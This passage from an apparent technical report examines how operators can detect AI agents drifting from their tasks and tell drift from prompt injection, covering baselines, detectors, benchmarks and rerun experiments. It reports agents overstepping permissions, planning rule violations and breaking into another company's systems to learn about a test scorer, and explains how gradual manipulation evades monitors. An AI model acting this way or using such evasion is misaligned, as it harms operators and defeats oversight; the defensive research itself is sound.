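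Short runs also remove some causes of drift. An agent that works for 30 seconds has little earlier behaviour of its own to copy, and its context is unlikely to need compaction. It can still adopt a changed objective from stored memory.

Pooling works only if the records show which actions came from agents. Help Net Security's *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (2026) describes a survey by the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, in which 53 per cent of engineers logged agents' actions under their own identities or access tokens. A baseline built from such logs would mix the engineer's habits with the agent's.

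### Recording the wrong behaviour as normal

If the shop's agent was already spending half its time on the checkout when the shop recorded the baseline, later checkout work would look normal. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026) claims that agents often exceed their intended permissions during routine operations. If so, an ordinary week's logs make a poor baseline.

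The claim comes from a survey commissioned by Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, so it is better read as an argument than as a measurement. The agents that Cao and colleagues tested also overstepped often, but on tasks designed to elicit this behaviour, so the experiments don't show how often deployed agents overstep.

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes strict conditions for recording a baseline in a bank. For the most critical agents, the operator must collect at least 500 runs that cover the agent's documented tasks, including unusual cases. The runs must not vary too much, and people must approve the reasoning in at least 10 per cent of them.

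Suppose 10 of the 500 runs had drifted. Reviewers who read 50 runs at random would miss all ten about a third of the time. The drifted runs would have little effect on an average over all 500. They could have more effect on a threshold set at the largest difference among 20 supposedly good runs, as in the shop's example, because a single drifted run could raise the threshold enough to hide similar drift later. If half the runs had drifted, reviewers would almost certainly read some of them, but they might not recognise the drift, because extra work on the checkout can look like diligence.

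A baseline becomes invalid when the operator or a supplier changes the agent. Under Narayanan and Nagaraj's rules, the operator must suspend the agent, discard the baseline and build another when the provider supplies a new model version. A change to the system prompt also requires new tests. Rebuilding the baseline prevents false alarms from an outdated comparison, but the new baseline will include any behaviour the update introduced. A company that recorded a new baseline just after the April 2025 update to GPT-4o could have recorded the model's flattery as normal. To avoid this, the operator can run the old and new versions on the same tasks and review the differences before replacing the baseline.

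### The same results for different reasons

Narayanan and Nagaraj give the hypothetical case of an agent that consistently approves 73 per cent of credit applications. If the agent starts approving them for different reasons, the approval rate won't reveal the change, although someone might be able to exploit the new reasons.

A record of actions would expose some of these changes. Suppose the shop's agent stopped recalculating totals from the orders and copied them from customers' emails instead. The invoices might stay correct for weeks, but the agent would be reading different files. The credit agent is a harder case because it could read the same files and call the same tools whatever its reasons were.

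Narayanan and Nagaraj therefore monitor the agent's stated reasoning, the text that it writes before it acts. A separate model, which stays fixed, converts this text into an embedding, a list of numbers in which texts with similar meanings should have similar values. If $\mathbf g$ is the average embedding of the approved runs and $\mathbf p_t$ is the average of the latest 100, the drift score is

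$$D_t = 1-\frac{\mathbf g\cdot\mathbf p_t}{\lVert\mathbf g\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf p_t\rVert}.$$

The score is 0 when the two averages point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. For the most critical agents, the threshold was about 0.02, which corresponds to an angle of 11 to 12 degrees. If the score exceeds the threshold, the program brings in a human reviewer. If the score exceeds 1.5 times the threshold, or stays above the threshold too long, the program takes the agent out of service.

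One common way to set the threshold is to split the 500 approved runs into two halves and measure how much their averages differ by chance. With a threshold set this way, the monitor flagged about 90 per cent of healthy critical agents instead of the intended 5 per cent. The threshold was too low because the expected difference between two averages depends on $1/n_1+1/n_2$, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of runs in each. This sum is 0.008 for two halves of 250 runs, but 0.012 for a baseline of 500 runs and a recent window of 100, so healthy agents' scores were typically 50 per cent higher than those used to set the threshold. Narayanan and Nagaraj corrected this by calibrating with samples of 500 and 100 runs.

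After the correction, the monitor flagged all seven simulated agents with inserted drift and none of the ten healthy ones. But the embeddings were randomly generated vectors, and the inserted drift was large enough to produce scores of 3.3 to 8.3 times the threshold. The test shows that the calculation works when drift moves the embeddings that far, but not that a change of reasons would do so in real text. An explanation that cites an applicant's income and one that cites the applicant's postcode might have quite similar embeddings.

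The stated reasoning may also omit what determined the decision. Narayanan and Nagaraj cite research showing that features of the input can influence a model's explanation without appearing in it, and they treat stated reasoning only as a proxy. The credit agent could keep writing its old justification after the basis of its decisions had changed. Conversely, a change of tone like the one in *ContextEcho*'s coding sessions might move the embeddings even if the agent's reasons stayed the same.

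Stated reasoning is still worth recording. GPT-5 mini openly planned some of its violations in the coding experiments, and the trading agents' descriptions of their goals largely matched what they did. A shift in stated reasoning is therefore a good reason to investigate, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that nothing has changed. A bank could test the credit agent's stated reasons more directly by submitting pairs of applications that differ in one fact and checking which facts change the decision.

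### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 10 of 10,000 runs drift. A detector catches 90 per cent of drifting runs and raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of normal ones. It produces 9 real alarms and about 200 false ones, so only about 4 per cent of its alarms are real. More generally, if $p$ is the share of runs that drift, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are real}=\frac{pd}{pd+(1-p)f}.$$

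Improving the detection rate would hardly help in this example, because catching every case of drift would add only one real alarm. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09 per cent, or one normal run in 1,100. To confirm that rate with 95 per cent confidence, the operator would need more than 3,000 normal runs in a row without a false alarm.

Published false-alarm rates are often much higher than 2 per cent. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites monitors that check recorded runs against formal rules. These monitors catch most attacks but raise alarms on 29.3 per cent of harmless runs. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a monitor that flags programming agents when they return to the same states too often. At its strictest threshold, it raised no false alarms in the test but caught only 11.3 per cent of failures. The table applies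 these rates to 10,000 runs of which 10 drift, and generously assumes that the monitors would detect drift as well as they detected attacks or failures.

| Detector | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 9 | 200 | 4% |
| Dubey's monitor, in the test with 17% false alarms | 5 | 1,700 | 0.3% |
| Monitors cited in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* | At most 10 | 2,900 | At most 0.3% |
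| *Automata from Agent Traces*, strictest threshold | 1 | None in the test | All in the test |

Somebody has to investigate these alarms. In a survey by the security vendor Abnormal AI, reported by Help Net Security, just over half of respondents said their organisations typically needed at least four hours to investigate and resolve a behavioural anomaly. At four hours each, the 209 alarms in the example would take 836 hours. The survey measured elapsed time for anomalies of all kinds, so the actual work might be much less, especially if reviewers can dismiss false alarms quickly.

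A second check can remove many of the false alarms. If a model judge with the same 90 per cent detection rate and 2 per cent false-alarm rate reviewed only the flagged runs, about 8 real alarms and 4 false ones would remain. This assumes that the two detectors' errors are unrelated, but an unusual though legitimate month-end job might trigger a false alarm from both.

The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common drift is. If one run in ten drifted, 83 per cent of the original detector's alarms would be real. The studies described here don't provide a reliable rate of drift for deployed agents, so an operator can't assume either figure.

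### A fixed baseline or a moving one

Helm and colleagues' simulation showed that fixed limits raise alarms on legitimate change, while moving limits can miss slow change. To see how large a missed change can become, suppose the shop's agent works one session a week, and the average share of its edits outside the billing folder starts at 4 per cent and rises by half a percentage point each week. If the standard deviation is 2 points, a fixed limit three standard deviations above the starting average is 10 per cent, which the average reaches after 12 weeks.

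A moving baseline that averages the previous four sessions stays only 1.25 points behind the trend. The limit is 6 points above that average, so the trend alone never triggers an alarm, even though 30 per cent of the agent's edits fall outside the billing folder after a year. Someone who wants to redirect the agent can exploit the same weakness by keeping each change small enough to stay within the moving limit.

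A fixed limit would catch this rise, but if the shop openly added documentation work, the limit would also raise an alarm every week until somebody updated it. Narayanan and Nagaraj keep the baseline fixed until the operator or the provider changes the agent. This suits a new model or prompt, which arrives on a known date. But customers and their requests can change gradually, and the paper lists slow change in an agent's normal work as an open problem for the method's calibration.

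The shop could compare each session with both the original baseline and a recent one. After a year, comparison with the original would show the full rise of 26 percentage points. A reviewer still couldn't tell from the statistics whether the rise was legitimate, and would need the record of what the shop had asked the agent to do.

### What organisations report

Abnormal AI's survey, published in November 2026, covered 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. According to IT Brew, 87 per cent said behavioural baselining was mostly or fully in operation, while 43.6 per cent found it difficult to define normal behaviour for agents. The 87 per cent figure covers baselines for users and systems in general, rather than for agents specifically. About 76 per cent of respondents kept baselines for user sign-ins, compared with roughly half for AI agents.

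Other answers are harder to reconcile. *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents* (Geller, 2026) reports that 46 per cent of respondents said they couldn't establish safe baselines for agents. Yet about two in five rated their organisations very or extremely effective at establishing and maintaining them, which leaves few in between. About 72 per cent also said they were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour by non-human identities, a category that includes agents, than by people. That is surprising because only about half had baselines for agents at all.

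Abnormal AI has a commercial interest in these results. It sells security products based on behavioural monitoring and launched an AI security suite in September 2026, according to ITPro's *Abnormal AI taps new CMO in fresh growth drive*.

Surveys by other vendors suggest that many organisations lack the records a baseline needs. In the Palo Alto Networks survey, 40 per cent of organisations had been unable to reconstruct an agent's actions, and only 36 per cent could monitor AI behaviour in production. ITmedia's *AIエージェントを「追えない、止められない」 約半数が経験する“暴走”、浮上する3つの盲点* reports that only 12.5 per cent of the more than 380 organisations surveyed by Salt Security could trace all their agents from the first instruction to the final result. More than 60 per cent needed hours or days of manual work to find out what a particular agent had done the day before.

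Security practitioners Lenny Zeltser and Sounil Yu ran a separate survey of over 300 professionals. Zeltser reports in *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* that respondents most often secured AI with general-purpose tools they already had. Agents' credentials, prompts, retrieved content and memory were among the assets least likely to have dedicated controls.

All these surveys record what people say about their organisations. None tested whether a baseline would have caught a drifting agent. Research on this question is also scarce. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) found that none of the agent defences it reviewed directly addressed anomaly detection while an agent carries out its task. The closest approaches monitored how agents used their tools.

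## Telling drift from manipulation by behaviour alone

If the shop's baseline works and an alarm leads a reviewer to the session the agent spent on the checkout, the shop still needs to know whether somebody redirected the agent. If so, the text that redirected it may still be in the issue tracker, where other agents could read it. If not, the shop would do better to examine the agent's prompt, summaries and model.

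On one view, the order of an agent's steps can distinguish manipulation from drift. Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) argue in *AgentDrift* that successful prompt injections follow a characteristic sequence. The agent works normally, reads a planted instruction partway through its task, and then begins to serve the attacker. It receives the instruction through a tool that reads data, such as an inbox tool, and does the damage with a tool that changes something, such as a payment tool. They use this sequence to tell attacked runs from normal ones. Using it to tell manipulation from drift also requires assuming that agents without an attacker don't change their behaviour in the same way.

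The opposing view is that both causes can produce the same steps. For pressured drift, this follows from Snyk's example of the wiki page, which an attacker and a well-meaning team could have written in identical words. The model receives the same text either way, so

$$P(\text{actions}\mid\text{text, attacker})=P(\text{actions}\mid\text{text, honest writer}).$$

Once an investigator knows what the agent read, the agent's actions provide no further evidence of the writer's motives. An attacker may write differently from an honest colleague, but the investigator would find that evidence in the text itself.

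The argument is weaker for unprompted drift, because the drifting agent and the manipulated one have read different text. Their actions might therefore differ, but only experiments can show whether they do.

### Evidence that leaves the odds unchanged

Bayes' theorem gives the size of the difference that an investigator would need. If $M$ is manipulation, $D$ is drift and $E$ is something the agent did, then

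$$\frac{P(M\mid E)}{P(D\mid E)}=\frac{P(M)}{P(D)}\times\frac{P(E\mid M)}{P(E\mid D)}.$$

The odds of manipulation versus drift after seeing the evidence are the odds before seeing it, multiplied by the ratio of the evidence's probability under manipulation to its probability under drift. If the evidence is equally likely under both, this ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same.

Suppose that in 1,000 of the shop's runs, three drift, one is manipulated and 996 are normal. An out-of-scope tool call occurs in 60 per cent of the drifting runs, 60 per cent of the manipulated ones and 2 per cent of the normal ones. Such a call raises the probability that a run has drifted or been manipulated from 0.4 per cent to about 11 per cent. But drift is still three times as likely as manipulation, because the call is equally common in both. A detector can therefore be very good at identifying abnormal runs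 without providing any information about the cause.

Collecting more of the same evidence doesn't help distinguish drift from manipulation. If each out-of-scope call is equally likely under both causes, and the calls are otherwise unrelated, odds that start at three to one are still three to one after ten calls.

The timing or order of calls could still be informative when the calls themselves are not. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80 per cent of manipulated agents make their first out-of-scope call within two steps of reading an outside document, compared with 20 per cent of drifting agents. This pattern would multiply the odds of manipulation by four, from one to three to four to three, making manipulation slightly more likely than drift. Using timing or order this way requires measured percentages, and the one for drifting agents has to come from agents that drifted without an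 attacker.

### The AgentDrift benchmark

AgentDrift, released in September 2026, contains 12,536 trajectories covering email, banking, web browsing, programming and medical records. Llama 3.3 70B generated all of them, including the tool outputs.

| Class | Trajectories | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 4,000 | The agent completes its task normally |
| Attacked | 5,536 | The agent reads a planted instruction and takes at least one step for the attacker |
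| Failed attack | 1,500 | The agent reads a planted instruction, refuses it and finishes its task |
| Hard negative | 1,500 | Legitimate content looks suspicious, but the agent does only what the user asked |

Despite its name, the benchmark is about injected instructions and has no class for agents that drift by themselves. It is unrelated to Rath's *Agent Drift*, which is about agents without an attacker.

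Each of the 71,024 steps is labelled as one of four types: benign, injection point, hijacked or failed injection. In 3,136 of the attacked runs, the agent works for the attacker from the injection to the end of the run. In 1,500, it does so for one or two steps, then detects the attack and returns to its task. In the remaining 900, it continues its task after reading the attacker's instruction, later takes one step for the attacker, and then returns to its task.

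The prompts that produced the data specified these patterns, so the benchmark can't show that real attacks follow them. The timing also barely varies, since the agent reads the planted instruction at its second step in all 900 delayed attacks. No run has more than 11 steps, so the data can't show an agent changing direction gradually over a long session.

Pinjari and Saint-Germain also had Llama review the finished trajectories. It rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 hard negatives as malicious because they contained suspicious content. A manual check of 1,200 trajectories from all classes found that 99.6 per cent were labelled correctly, and confirmed that Llama was wrong about the hard negatives. If the shop asked a similar model whether an attacker had caused its agent's detour, the answer might depend mostly on how alarming the comments in the tracker sounded.

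### DriftNet

In *DriftNet*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) trained a detector on this benchmark. An existing language model converts the text of each step into 768 numbers. Four more numbers describe any email or web addresses in the agent's action, mainly whether they lie outside the user's known contacts and organisations. A small neural network then processes the whole sequence, estimates whether an attack succeeded, and labels every step.

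The test used 1,722 trajectories whose tasks did not appear in the training data. For comparison, the researchers trained a simple classifier on features such as the number of outside recipients and suspicious words.

| Class | Flagged by DriftNet | Flagged by the simple classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 763 of 775 (98.5%) | 57.9% |
| Benign | 8 of 525 (1.5%) | 9.0% |
| Failed attack | 0 of 218 | 17.0% |
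| Hard negative | 6 of 204 (2.9%) | 8.3% |

DriftNet's F1 score was 0.983. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of alarms that are real, with recall $R$, the share of attacks detected:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

In 98.7 per cent of attacked runs, DriftNet also found the exact step where the injection entered. Its advantage over the simple classifier was greatest when only a few steps served the attacker. It caught 98.6 per cent of the attacks from which the agent recovered, compared with 11.1 per cent for the classifier, and 93.2 per cent of the delayed attacks, compared with 17.1 per cent.

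Pinjari and Saint-Germain take this pattern as direct support for the idea that attacks have a recognisable shape. I think it supports only the narrower claim that a network can learn the shapes the researchers asked Llama to write.

DriftNet also uses more than behaviour. Its input includes the agent's written reasoning and the text that tools returned, including planted instructions. In failed attacks, the agent explains its refusal in an average of 54 words, so DriftNet might identify these runs from the explanation without using the agent's later actions.

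Many of the fictional users and companies appear mostly in one class, which may also have helped DriftNet. A lookup based only on their identity correctly classified 86.9 per cent of the test runs as attacked or not. However, their identity can't explain how DriftNet found the right step within a run.

The 12 attacks that DriftNet missed are more relevant to drift than the ones it caught. In 11 of them, the agent took only internal actions, such as freezing a card, moving an email to a folder or running a test. In nine, the step labelled as the injection contained no legible instruction, probably because of errors in the generated data. Most of these runs look much like unprompted drift, because the agent does something unrelated to its task with no outside recipient or planted text to explain it. DriftNet gave 11 of the 12 a probability of attack below 12 per cent. It might overlook real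 drift in the same way, but a dozen faulty examples aren't enough to show that.

### What a test against normal runs can establish

DriftNet's test measured how often it flags attacked runs and how often it flags runs in which the agent kept to its task. To treat an alarm as a sign of manipulation rather than drift, the shop also needs to know how often DriftNet flags runs that drift without an attacker.

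If drift is again three times as common as manipulation, the chance that an abnormal run involves manipulation is 25 per cent before any alarm. If DriftNet flagged 95 per cent of drifting runs, an alarm would raise that chance only to 26 per cent. If it flagged 5 per cent of them, an alarm would raise it to 87 per cent. DriftNet's published accuracy would be the same in both cases.

The hard negatives show that DriftNet doesn't flag everything with suspicious wording, but they narrow the possibilities only a little because the agents in those runs were still doing what the user asked.

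Measuring the missing number requires labelled examples of unprompted drift. Most of the datasets that Pinjari and Saint-Germain review contain attacks or ordinary mistakes. The closest to what the shop needs is StepShield, which has 9,429 trajectories from coding agents, some of which leak data, extend their own privileges or take destructive actions without an injected instruction. StepShield marks the step where each rogue run diverges and pairs that run with a clean one, but it doesn't cover prompt injection. Rath released no dataset. Pinjari and Saint-Germain mention no dataset that labels both unprompted drift and manipulation, but they were comparing injection labels rather than looking for one.

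Adding StepShield's rogue runs to AgentDrift's attacked ones wouldn't solve the problem. The two sets differ in their agents, tasks and tools, so a detector could score well by recognising which dataset a run came from. A fair test would use the same agent and tasks for both classes. The shop could plant harmless instructions about the checkout in some test runs, then collect other runs in which the agent turned to the checkout without such instructions. If unprompted drift is rare, collecting enough examples of it could take thousands of runs.

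### Rare attacks, new tools and other benchmarks

Detectors of this kind may not work well even on the attacks they were built to find. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviewed 11 evaluations in October 2026. Attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86 per cent of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share.

Abbasi and colleagues then tested several detectors on AgentDrift and on AgentDojo, an older benchmark with recorded runs of real models in simulated workplaces. One detector was their reconstruction of DriftNet, because the original's code and weights were not public. The table gives the probability that each detector ranks a random attacked run above a random normal one, which would be 0.5 by chance.

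| What the detector uses | AgentDrift | AgentDrift with tool names hidden | AgentDojo, after training on AgentDrift | AgentDojo, after training on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, such as run length and number of different tools | 0.830 | 0.830 | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.787 | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Behaviour and the order of tools | 0.936 | 0.674 | 0.513 | 0.840 |
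| Meaning of each step's text (reconstruction of DriftNet) | 0.998 | – | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Words in each step | 0.999 | – | 0.520 | 0.996 |

Rare attacks cause the same problem with false alarms as rare drift. If 2 per cent of runs were attacked, the detector that uses behaviour and tool counts would raise about 12 false alarms for each real one, even though it ranked runs well. About 12 per cent of its alarms would be real if all the normal runs were ordinary, but only 4 per cent if they were all hard negatives. The study did not include drifting runs, which would be another kind of run without an attacker.

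New tools caused a different problem. The detector that uses the order of tool calls was the best of the three behavioural detectors when it recognised every tool and the worst when it recognised none. Its ranking switched when it recognised roughly half. With all tool names hidden, its false-alarm rate rose from 4.5 to 73.7 per cent. Hiding some names at random during training kept that rate between 5 and 7 per cent, though the detector still ranked runs less well than before. The shop would face this problem if it gave its agent a new set of tools and kept the old detector.

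None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift, including the reconstruction of DriftNet, did better than chance on AgentDojo. The same designs worked on AgentDojo when the researchers trained them there, so the task was learnable. The detectors had apparently learned artefacts of how each benchmark was made. In AgentDrift, for example, the token "2026" appears in 74 per cent of benign training runs but only 5 per cent of attacked ones. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed phrases appears in almost every successful attack and in no benign run.

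The AgentDojo column on the right offers some support for a behavioural signature. Those runs came from real models, and a detector that used only behaviour and the order of tools ranked them correctly 84 per cent of the time. But 81 per cent of the successful attacks came from a single model, so the detector may partly have recognised that model's habits. The detector was also again separating attacked runs from normal ones, not from runs that had drifted.

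One monitor, AlignmentCheck from Meta's LlamaFirewall software, did carry over to AgentDojo. It shows a language model the user's request and the agent's actions, and asks whether the latest action serves a goal the user did not set. Without training on either benchmark, it scored 0.930 on AgentDojo with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. At a 2 per cent attack rate, however, most alarms under its own decision rule would still be false. Only 10 per cent would be real with Llama and 32 per cent with Claude.

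AlignmentCheck tests whether an agent is pursuing a goal that the user did not set, which makes it a poor guide to the cause. An agent that drifts to the checkout by itself is pursuing such a goal, so AlignmentCheck should flag it whether or not there was an attacker.

### Comparing actions with the agent's purpose

*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, published by Microsoft researchers in November 2026, gives the monitor more to compare the agent's actions with. A language model writes an intent profile from the organisation's policies, the description of the agent's role and its technical configuration. The profile covers the agent's purpose, permitted tasks, tools, data and limits. If $C(a_t,h_t,P)$ is 1 when action $a_t$ fits profile $P$ in context $h_t$, and 0 when it does not, then a trajectory $\tau$ shows drift if at least one action fails to fit:

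$$\text{Drift}(\tau,P)\iff \exists t:\ C(a_t,h_t,P)=0.$$

The paper's threat model includes only attackers, but this definition doesn't mention a cause. If the profile of the shop's agent limits it to invoices, turning to the checkout meets the definition whether the agent does so unprompted or because of a planted instruction.

The researchers tested whether the profile helps a language model separate honest requests from hostile ones, without training a special network for the task. Their benchmark has 887 interactions with 35 fictional agents. Each interaction is benign, out of scope, abusive or malicious. An out-of-scope request is an honest one for something the agent isn't meant to do, while an abusive one deliberately misuses the agent without trying to breach security. The model's F1 score for out-of-scope requests was 8 per cent when it was given the original policies and configuration,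 and 76 per cent when it was given the profile. The average over all four classes rose from 45 to 79 per cent.

This approach comes closer than DriftNet to separating honest pressure from an attack. But its labels describe the request rather than the agent's behaviour, and the model assigns them before the agent acts. No label covers drift that arises within the agent. The malicious label also requires an explicit attack objective, so the model has no basis for recognising an attack that imitates an honest complaint.

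The researchers also tested the profile on 10,536 completed AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o. A monitor with the profile ranked a successful attack above another run 94.9 per cent of the time, against 89.7 per cent with the raw configuration and 84.3 per cent with only the trajectory. AlignmentCheck reached 90.9 per cent. But at a fixed threshold, 95.9 per cent of AlignmentCheck's alarms were correct, against 75.9 per cent for the monitor with the profile.

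Only 97 of these runs had no attack. Another 7,959 contained attacks that failed, so the experiment mostly tested whether the monitor could tell successful attacks from unsuccessful ones. That is useful for an operator who knows that an attack took place, but not for one who is trying to find out whether there was an attack.

### Gradual manipulation

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, from June 2026, gives good reason to doubt that a sudden change in an agent's behaviour suggests an attack. It draws on a year in which the company's own testers attacked deployed agents. An investigator without a detector trained on both drift and manipulation might use such rules of thumb, in this case because drift is often gradual.

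One of Microsoft's new categories is session context contamination, in which an attacker introduces information early in a session that biases the agent's later reasoning without setting off a safety control at any single step. The testers found both this and incremental escalation, in which each step looks acceptable but the combined result does not, very effective and difficult to detect. Microsoft publishes no success rates, so the findings show that gradual manipulation works on real systems but not how common it is.

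In the shop's log, such an attack could look just like the innocent progression from a shared library to a broken checkout test to a slow function nearby. Microsoft recommends analysing behaviour over the full session, which should make the gradual change easier to notice but would also reveal gradual drift.

Drift can also be sudden. In Chen's compaction experiments, agents obeyed a rule while it was in their context and often broke it once a summary had left it out. If the shop's agent read a customer's email just after such a summary and then broke a rule, a reviewer could easily mistake the email for the cause.

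Another rule of thumb is that manipulation benefits an outsider. In AgentDrift, 53.7 per cent of attacked runs contain an action directed at an outside email address, compared with 10.0 per cent of benign ones. Such an action helps distinguish attacked runs from normal behaviour, but the simulated attackers may have been unusually uniform. Pinjari and Saint-Germain gave Llama six kinds of attack goal, and it tended to turn all of them into sending something to an outsider. Data theft attacks had an outside recipient 57 per cent of the time, and attacks meant to delete or damage something still had one 50 per cent of the time.

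Even in this data, about a third of attacked runs involve no outside email or web address. A saboteur who only wants the invoices to stay wrong doesn't need the agent to contact anyone. Agents without an attacker also affect outsiders, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems to learn about a test's scorer.

I would still give this sign some weight in an extreme case. If the shop's agent sent money to a stranger's account, ordinary drift would explain this poorly, because the agent would have had little reason to choose that account. Investigators could also look for where the agent got the account number.

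Recurrence is the least reliable of these signs, because a single attack can affect many runs. Microsoft reports that one successful injection can be enough to plant instructions in an agent's stored memory, and the agent then carries them into later sessions. The shop's agent could therefore return to the checkout every Monday because of one planted note, even if the model has no disposition to do so.

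Drift may happen only once. Cao and colleagues' agents overstepped repeatedly on some tasks and never on others, so drift on a task the shop assigns once a year would appear as an isolated case. Recurrence would be better evidence of drift if the agent turned to the checkout in sessions that shared no memory or documents. To check this, the shop would have to examine what the agent read in each session as well as what it did.

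## Telling drift from manipulation by tracing the cause

A planted instruction, an honest complaint and the agent's own earlier edits can all lead to the same checkout work, but they enter the run in different places. An investigator who finds what changed the agent's direction can therefore rule out explanations that would otherwise fit its behaviour. For example, if the agent would have started working on the checkout without reading anything about it, nobody's comment caused the change.

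Reading the log is a weak way to establish the cause of a deviation, because what came before the deviation need not have caused it. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) gives an example from a collection of attacks on agents. About 84.9 per cent of the successful attacks reached the agent through the responses of online services, but 84.6 per cent of the tasks delivered the attack that way. The first figure therefore mostly reflects how the benchmark's designers distributed the attacks, and is little evidence that agents are especially vulnerable to attacks by that route. Language models are also poor at finding causes in logs. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, cites a benchmark on which the best method identified the step responsible for a failure only about 14 per cent of the time.

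### Removing one input and running the agent again

An experiment gives better evidence. It has five steps:

1. Restore the agent's context, files, memory and tools to a point just before it changed direction.
2. Replace one suspect input with neutral text of about the same length, and leave everything else as it was.
3. Run the agent several times from the original state and several times from the altered one.
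4. Compare how often it deviates.
5. If it deviates much less often without the input, find out who or what produced that input.

Suppose the shop's agent repaired a broken checkout test, then read a comment in the issue tracker asking the code's maintainer to speed up the checkout first. The agent soon abandoned the invoices. The comment may have redirected it, or it may have been copying its own checkout edits. To test which, the shop can replace the agent's history with the record and matching files from a clean run, in which the agent had worked only on invoices by the same stage. The table gives invented results for 20 runs in each condition.

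| Agent's earlier steps | Runs that deviate with the comment | Runs that deviate with neutral text |
|---|---|---|
| Original, including checkout edits | 14 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Clean, with invoice work only | 13 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

Replacing the comment lowers the deviation rate from 70 to 15 per cent (3 of 20 runs), while the clean history hardly changes it (13 of 20). If the comment had no effect, two sets of 20 runs would differ by as much as 70 and 15 per cent about once in 1,000 comparisons, so the comment is very likely a cause. If the clean history had lowered the rate to 3 runs and replacing the comment had left it at 13, the evidence would have pointed to copying.

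A single rerun could easily have given the wrong answer. The agent still deviates in 15 per cent of runs without the comment, and if the shop had seen only one of those, it would have wrongly cleared the comment. Conversely, if the agent turned to the checkout 70 per cent of the time whatever it read, it would stay on the invoices in 30 per cent of reruns without the comment, and a shop that saw only one of those would blame a harmless comment.

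More reruns help only if the investigator compares success rates. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible for a failure if at least one replacement leads to success. If each rerun had a 30 per cent chance of succeeding anyway, five replacements of an irrelevant step would produce at least one success 83 per cent of the time.

Shah's method also helps to find when an agent made its decision. The program reruns the agent many times from each step without changing its input. The agent probably decided at the last step where rerunning it still changes the outcome. In Shah's example, a support agent reads a planted instruction, decides to issue a refund and then issues it. The agent committed itself one step before the tool call that issued the refund. Once the shop knows when its own agent committed itself to the checkout, it can limit its search for the cause to what the agent had read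 by then.

### Restoring the run accurately

The comparison is reliable only if the restored state is complete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random. They restored each state five times and used a fixed program, not a language model, to continue from it. The five copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved states had omitted the position in the sequence of random numbers. After the researchers added it, every copy matched the original.

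Agreement between copies therefore doesn't show that they reproduce the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend comparing an unedited restored run with the live one, and report that no measured rate of agreement had been published for any of the earlier methods they examined. In their own test, the final scores were the same in every condition. The test doesn't show how much such errors matter when a language model makes the decisions.

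The edited history must also match the files. If the shop removed the checkout edits from the agent's context but left them in the code, the agent would find changes it had no record of making, and its reaction might be unrelated to the original cause.

### Hiding the task instead of the suspect text

The removal test requires a suspected input to remove. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, avoid this requirement by re-running the agent with its assigned task hidden, a method they call masked re-execution. They reason that when a planted instruction takes over an agent, the agent's next action depends mostly on the planted text and hardly on the user's request.

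Their program runs the model a second time alongside the agent. The second run receives everything the tools have returned, but neither the user's task nor the agent's earlier actions. The program prompts it to summarise this material and carry out any instructions the material contains. If the agent is about to make a tool call that closely resembles one from the second run, the program stops the agent. An instruction that the agent ignores doesn't trigger an alarm, because only the second run acts on it.

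On AgentDojo's 629 attack cases, the method reduced the average success rate of four kinds of attack on GPT-4o from 16.1 to 0.24 per cent. It also doubled the number of model calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack fell from 80 to 68 per cent. The method raised false alarms on 9 of 97 ordinary tasks. In all nine, the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues regard these alarms as warnings of a real security risk.

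Those nine cases show why an alarm does not prove manipulation. An honest comment in a tool's output, such as "please speed up the checkout first", is also an instruction, and the second run would probably follow it. An alarm is, however, evidence against the agent having copied its own earlier actions, because the second run never sees them.

The absence of an alarm is harder to interpret. A complaint that the checkout is slow contains no instruction, so the second run might not act on it even if the complaint had redirected the agent. The method also misses attacks that work without a tool call. Of 66 attacks that evaded it across three models, 73 per cent succeeded through the agent's written reply, for example by persuading the user to make an expensive purchase.

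### Comparing activations before and after a document

An earlier method, from *Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024), looks inside the model for the effect of a document. The paper defines "task drift" as a departure from the user's instructions caused by instructions in outside data. This excludes unprompted drift, so the term is much narrower than "goal drift".

They recorded the model's activations after it had read the task, and again after it had read the task and a document together. They then subtracted:

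$$\Delta = a(\text{task and document}) - a(\text{task}).$$

A simple classifier learned to distinguish the differences produced by clean documents from those produced by documents with an inserted instruction. Such a difference reflects what a particular document added to the task, whereas the persona directions described earlier represent traits. It could also help locate the instruction, since a related measure rose as the model processed more of it.

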